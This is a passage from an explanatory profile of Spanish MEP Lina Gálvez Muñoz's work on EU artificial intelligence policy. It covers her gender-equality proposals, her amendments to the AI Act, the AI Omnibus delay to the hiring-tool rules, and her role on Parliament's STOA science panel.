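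Her remedy is gender mainstreaming, which means considering how every policy affects women and men, even those that seem unrelated to gender. In the interview, she asked for more data broken down by sex, budgets that track who benefits, and gender equality conditions on EU funds, similar to the existing environmental ones. The managers of an AI programme might then have to show who received the grants and jobs, and could lose funding if it made inequality worse. She did not say how much worse inequality would have to get, or who would decide.

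She has since worked on part of this herself, as rapporteur for FEMM's draft opinion on how the EU should track its spending, according to meetings listed in her website's diary in June 2026. The EU already has one rule of this kind, which she praised in 2021. It requires organisations such as universities to have a gender equality plan to receive money from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. These plans may help women researchers get jobs and promotions, but they do not require anyone to test algorithms.

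She has rarely connected AI with women in her plenary speeches. In the texts that the Partei des Fortschritts reproduces from December 2024 to January 2026, she does so directly only once, in January 2026, when she asked for democratic oversight of AI and an assessment of its effects on human rights, particularly those of women and girls. Two months earlier, she had listed women's limited participation in the "digital revolution" among the challenges for the EU's next gender equality strategy. The European Institute for Gender Equality has been more specific, asking for assessments of the effects on women to be part of applying the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

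FEMM has held several events on online violence under her leadership. In December 2024, she opened a hearing on women's safety, according to Agence Europe's *Protecting women against digital violence, imperative for European Union*. In March 2026, the committee organised a meeting where national and European MPs discussed stereotypes, disinformation and digital violence.

AI has made this violence easier to commit because anyone can now use it to put a real woman's face into pornography. Martínez Collado (2026), in *La pornografía 'deepfake' contra las mujeres políticas se extiende por Europa*, reported research by Agora Digitale Transformation that found women politicians were 33 times as likely to be victims as their male colleagues. This difference is much larger than any in the hiring experiments.

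Hiring more women in AI companies or improving training data, the remedies for biased hiring, would do little to stop people from deliberately making manipulated sexual images. Gálvez's 2020 amendments also included a directive on gender-based violence that covered online abuse, and funding for AI that detects and prevents it. In 2024 the EU adopted a directive that gives governments until June 2027 to make it a crime to share manipulated sexual images without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. FEMM has since held a hearing on whether existing law is enough, and FRA's *European Parliament Committee hearing on AI and gender-based violence* records that members also discussed new legislation, including the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act.

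## What did she do on the AI Act and in Parliament's science panel?

Gálvez Muñoz had a minor part in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act (vote)* (2023) lists the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache as Parliament's rapporteurs. Gálvez was then a vice-chair of ITRE, which sent the lead committees an opinion, but Eva Maydell of the EPP drafted it. Parltrack's *Activities of Miapetra KUMPULA-NATRI related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish Socialist, as a shadow rapporteur. Gálvez could only propose changes to the opinion.

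The Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring and software that reads employees' emotions (except for medical or safety reasons). High-risk systems, including those for hiring, education and credit scoring, must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy before companies can sell them. People who use a chatbot or see a deepfake must be able to find out that AI is involved. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces almost no new obligations. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and places extra duties on developers of the most powerful ones.

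### Her amendments in ITRE

Parltrack lists 30 amendments to the AI Act under Gálvez's name. She is the first signatory of 12 in the European Parliament's *Amendments 127* (2022), a file of proposals from ITRE members dated 31 March. Six or seven other Socialists co-signed each one. They included Ibán García del Blanco, who had been rapporteur for the 2020 resolution on AI ethics, so some of the wording may be his.

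All 12 concern recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose. Judges use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't impose a duty by itself.

Her broadest amendment would have required every AI system, whatever its risk tier, to respect a set of ethical principles, and would have made codes of conduct mandatory for everyone who develops or uses AI. The amendment would have needed matching articles to have any force. Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 included an article with six principles, which companies would make their "best efforts" to follow. In the final text, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the principles are in a recital and the codes are voluntary.

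Both versions have merit. General principles can cover a harmful use that nobody thought to put on the high-risk list, but an inspector would struggle to decide whether a spam filter shows enough "social responsibility", one of the principles the amendment names.

Another of her amendments, a minor one, appears in the Act almost unchanged. It described national rules meant to ensure that AI is "trustworthy and safe", where the Commission had written only "safe". Her amendments also added the environment to the interests that the law protects, and the first recital now mentions environmental protection. Other ITRE members proposed the same addition, Elena Kountoura of the Left in one proposal and the Socialists Eva Kaili and Ivo Hristov in another. Negotiators left out a reference to the European Green Deal and a passage on AI's use of natural resources and its carbon footprint.

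Gálvez and her co-signatories also wanted governments to be free to add national rules on transparency and human oversight. The final Act does not give governments that general freedom, because it is meant to set the same rules across the single market, but it does let them adopt laws that protect workers better.

The Commission's draft recital on manipulation covered only systems intended to distort people's behaviour. The amendment removed the references to intention in two places but kept a sentence on when intention "may not be presumed", which made it confusing. The Act now bans manipulative systems that have the aim or effect of distorting behaviour and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This is close to what the amendment was apparently meant to achieve. However, she would also have banned developing such systems, while the Act bans only selling them,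 putting them into service or using them.

### Gender equality and AI literacy

Three of the 12 amendments would have added gender equality to lists of rights. Negotiators added both gender equality and education, as one amendment proposed, to the recital on the rights that matter when deciding whether a system is high-risk. They left gender equality out of the recitals on manipulative AI and on AI in schools, although the schools recital now gives discrimination against women as an example. This makes little practical difference, because the Commission's draft already listed non-discrimination and EU law already bans sex discrimination.

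Gianna Gancia and Matteo Adinolfi of Italy's far-right Lega also raised the subject. They proposed a recital warning that AI could reinforce sexism in the labour market, and that automation would affect women more because more of them do routine work.

Her amendment on AI literacy had a more visible result. It defined literacy as the skills and knowledge people need to make informed use of AI, recognise its risks and "promote its democratic control". Parliament's June 2023 position included most of this passage, along with a request to promote literacy among people of all ages, "including women and girls". The final Act, adopted in 2024, omits women and girls but keeps a similar definition and refers to democratic control. More importantly, one of its articles requires companies that develop or use AI to take steps to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Members of other committees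 were working on the same law, so the lead committees may have taken the idea from one of them.

Gálvez probably signed other amendments that went beyond recitals. Adriana Maldonado López, a Spanish Socialist who signed all 12, also signed at least 15 more in ITRE, according to Parltrack's *211 Amendments of Adriana MALDONADO LÓPEZ related to 2021/0106(COD)*. If Gálvez signed those too, they would account for most of her remaining 18. One of these amendments introduced the word "deployer" for an organisation that uses an AI system, such as an employer. The Act uses that term where the Commission had written "user".

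### Workers' rights and biased data

The last of the 12 concerned AI at work. The Commission had already proposed to treat hiring and management software as high-risk, and Gálvez and her colleagues agreed. They wanted the recital to mention health and safety too, and to give trade unions access to any documentation the Act required for systems in their workplace. Kountoura went further and proposed a ban on AI in recruitment and management.

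Unions did not get the documents. Parliament's 2023 position would have required employers to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement" before using a high-risk system. The final Act, negotiated with the Council, only requires employers to inform them.

Kumpula-Natri tabled separate amendments for the whole S&D Group, and these did not carry Gálvez's name. One stated that the Act would not affect labour law, and the final text includes a longer version that also protects the right to strike. Another suggested a directive on assessing the impact of AI at work. The Act does not call for one, so the question was still unresolved when Parliament debated AI at work again in 2025.

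A third group amendment, on biased data, had more to do with gender bias in AI than any of the 12 that Gálvez signed first. Under it, developers were to pay "specific attention to the mitigation of possible biases" in their data and consider women, vulnerable groups and children in particular. The Act has almost the same phrase about biases but does not specifically mention women there. The amendment also supported letting developers use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, which the Act allows under strict conditions.

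### What the Act requires of a hiring tool

The Act requires the developer of a hiring tool to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination, so if a tool has learned to reject people with career breaks, the developer must do more than check whether the records mention sex. But the Act does not require developers to compare the selection rates of women and men, and it sets no limit on how far those rates may differ. The instructions for employers need to report how well the tool works for particular groups only "when appropriate".

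Checking a tool for bias against women is legally easier than checking it for racial bias, so the permission to use sensitive data matters less for this test. Data protection law gives special protection to information on ethnicity, health and sexual orientation, for example, but not to a person's sex. A developer therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis to check whether its tool treats women worse than men.

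Developers of hiring tools normally certify their own compliance. Public authorities can inspect the training data afterwards, much as EMPL wanted in 2020. An employer must follow the developer's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and put someone with suitable training and authority in charge of oversight. Before using the system at work, it must tell the affected employees and their representatives.

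The rejected warehouse applicant would gain less from the Act than from the 2020 opinion. The employer would have to tell her that it used AI to help decide on her application. If the decision affected her significantly, she could ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the outcome, a right EMPL had not demanded. But the Act would not give her a right to have a person reconsider her application. Private employers also generally don't have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it. That duty applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess people for credit or for life and health insurance.

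Some recruitment software avoids the high-risk rules because it does only a narrow task, such as converting CVs to a standard format. A tool that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics cannot use this exception, because the Act always treats profiling in these areas as high-risk.

### The delay to December 2027

These duties on hiring tools were due to start on 2 August 2026. The simplification regulation, or AI Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Outdoor Group's *European Parliament adopts Provisional agreement on AI Omnibus* (2026). The duties for AI used as a safety component in products covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, start on 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so applicants will probably have to wait for that too.

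Parliament approved the regulation on 16 June 2026. The Council of the EU adopted it on 29 June at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers, according to the Council's *Resultado de la votación* (2026).

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards and other support for companies were not ready. This is a serious practical problem, since a small developer may not know what "sufficiently representative" data means without a standard. But the delay leaves workers without the Act's notice and data rules for another 16 months. It probably also lets more existing hiring tools escape the rules, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Data protection and equality law still apply, as does the Act's ban on reading employees' emotions.

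The regulation also lets more organisations use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The 2024 Act had allowed only developers of high-risk systems to do this. The change could help companies find racial bias, but it also means more of them will handle very private information.

For the women's rights committee (FEMM), the most relevant change is probably a new ban on AI tools that undress people in images without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* linked the ban to a scandal over the chatbot Grok. The ban applies to the tools themselves, whereas the 2024 directive on violence against women targets people who share such images. FEMM had no formal part in the change, and the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists opinions from the committees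 on transport, culture and legal affairs, but none from FEMM or EMPL.

### Her votes on the two laws

Gálvez very probably voted for the AI Act. Parliament passed it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that 129 Socialists voted in favour, one abstained and none voted against. Another ten did not vote, but only two Spanish members of any party were absent.

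Her vote on the 2026 regulation is harder to infer. The regulation passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, many of them from the right. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* lists 114 Socialists in favour, four against and 11 abstaining. She probably supported it too, but a vote on the whole package would not show what she thought of the delay. She does not appear to have commented publicly on either law.

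### STOA and AI in science

STOA's members elected Gálvez First Vice-Chair in October 2024, under Christian Ehler, a German member of the EPP. The panel can commission studies, invite scientists to speak to members and publish policy options. It cannot propose, amend or vote on laws. Committees may ignore its findings, including those of a 2022 study on the EU's rules on AI in workplace management. As a vice-chair, Gálvez helps prepare the panel's programme, which gives her more influence over what it studies than over how Parliament uses the results.

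The panel held a workshop on generative AI in science on 29 April 2025. In legislation, the main question has been how far the AI Act should apply to researchers. Kumpula-Natri's amendments for the S&D Group included one to keep the Act from restricting scientific work if researchers follow recognised ethical standards. The final Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. A biologist who builds a model to predict how proteins fold therefore does not have to meet the high-risk requirements. The exemption does not cover software that her university uses to rank candidates for a job in her laboratory.

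Gálvez worked more directly on researchers' access to computing power. In January 2024, the Commission proposed that EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, develop and run "AI factories". Each combines a supercomputer suited to AI with a data centre and staff who help companies and scientists use it. A start-up could train a model there without buying its own chips.

Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Lina GÁLVEZ related to 2024/0016(CNS)* shows that she was mainly interested in the people who would use the machines. Four of the six amendments concern training, support or keeping skilled staff. One would have guaranteed specialised help for European scientists and AI experts, and another would have made a host's plans for training and retaining talent a factor in its selection. The other two would have had EuroHPC publicise the factories widely among start-ups and researchers, and support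 "trustworthy and ethical" AI.

These requests are sensible, since a supercomputer is of little use to a laboratory where nobody knows how to run a model on it. They are less convincing as a way to keep researchers in Europe, because she proposed training and coaching but not better pay or longer contracts, which probably matter more to someone with an offer from an American company. None of the amendments mentions women or gender balance, although in 2020 she had asked for gender conditions on EU technology funding.

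The legal procedure also limited what she could achieve, because the Council only had to consult Parliament on this law. Even amendments that Parliament adopted would have been only advisory.

She has continued to follow research funding as a member of ITRE. The European Parliament's *Lina GÁLVEZ* page lists a meeting with YERUN, a network of young research universities, about Horizon Europe and the programme that will replace it in 2028. The entry does not show how much of the next budget she would spend on AI or on what conditions.

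### Catastrophic risk

Gálvez does not appear to have addressed the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. None of the 12 amendments mentions it. This is not surprising, because in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, most of the debate on the Act was about discrimination, surveillance and product safety. But another ITRE member, Francesca Donato, did propose that people always be able to stop an autonomous robot quickly.

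The nearest text with a possible link to Gálvez is a further amendment, signed by Maldonado López, that would have given people "agency" over high-risk systems. The same paragraph's call for built-in limits that a system cannot override was already in the Commission's draft.

The final Act's chapter on general-purpose models does cover extreme risks. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a recital mentions chemical and biological weapons and problems of keeping a model under human control. Negotiators added these rules after Gálvez tabled her amendments. In the 2020 opinion, she called for human control of decisions such as whom to hire or dismiss, and in January 2026 she asked for democratic oversight of AI to protect human rights.
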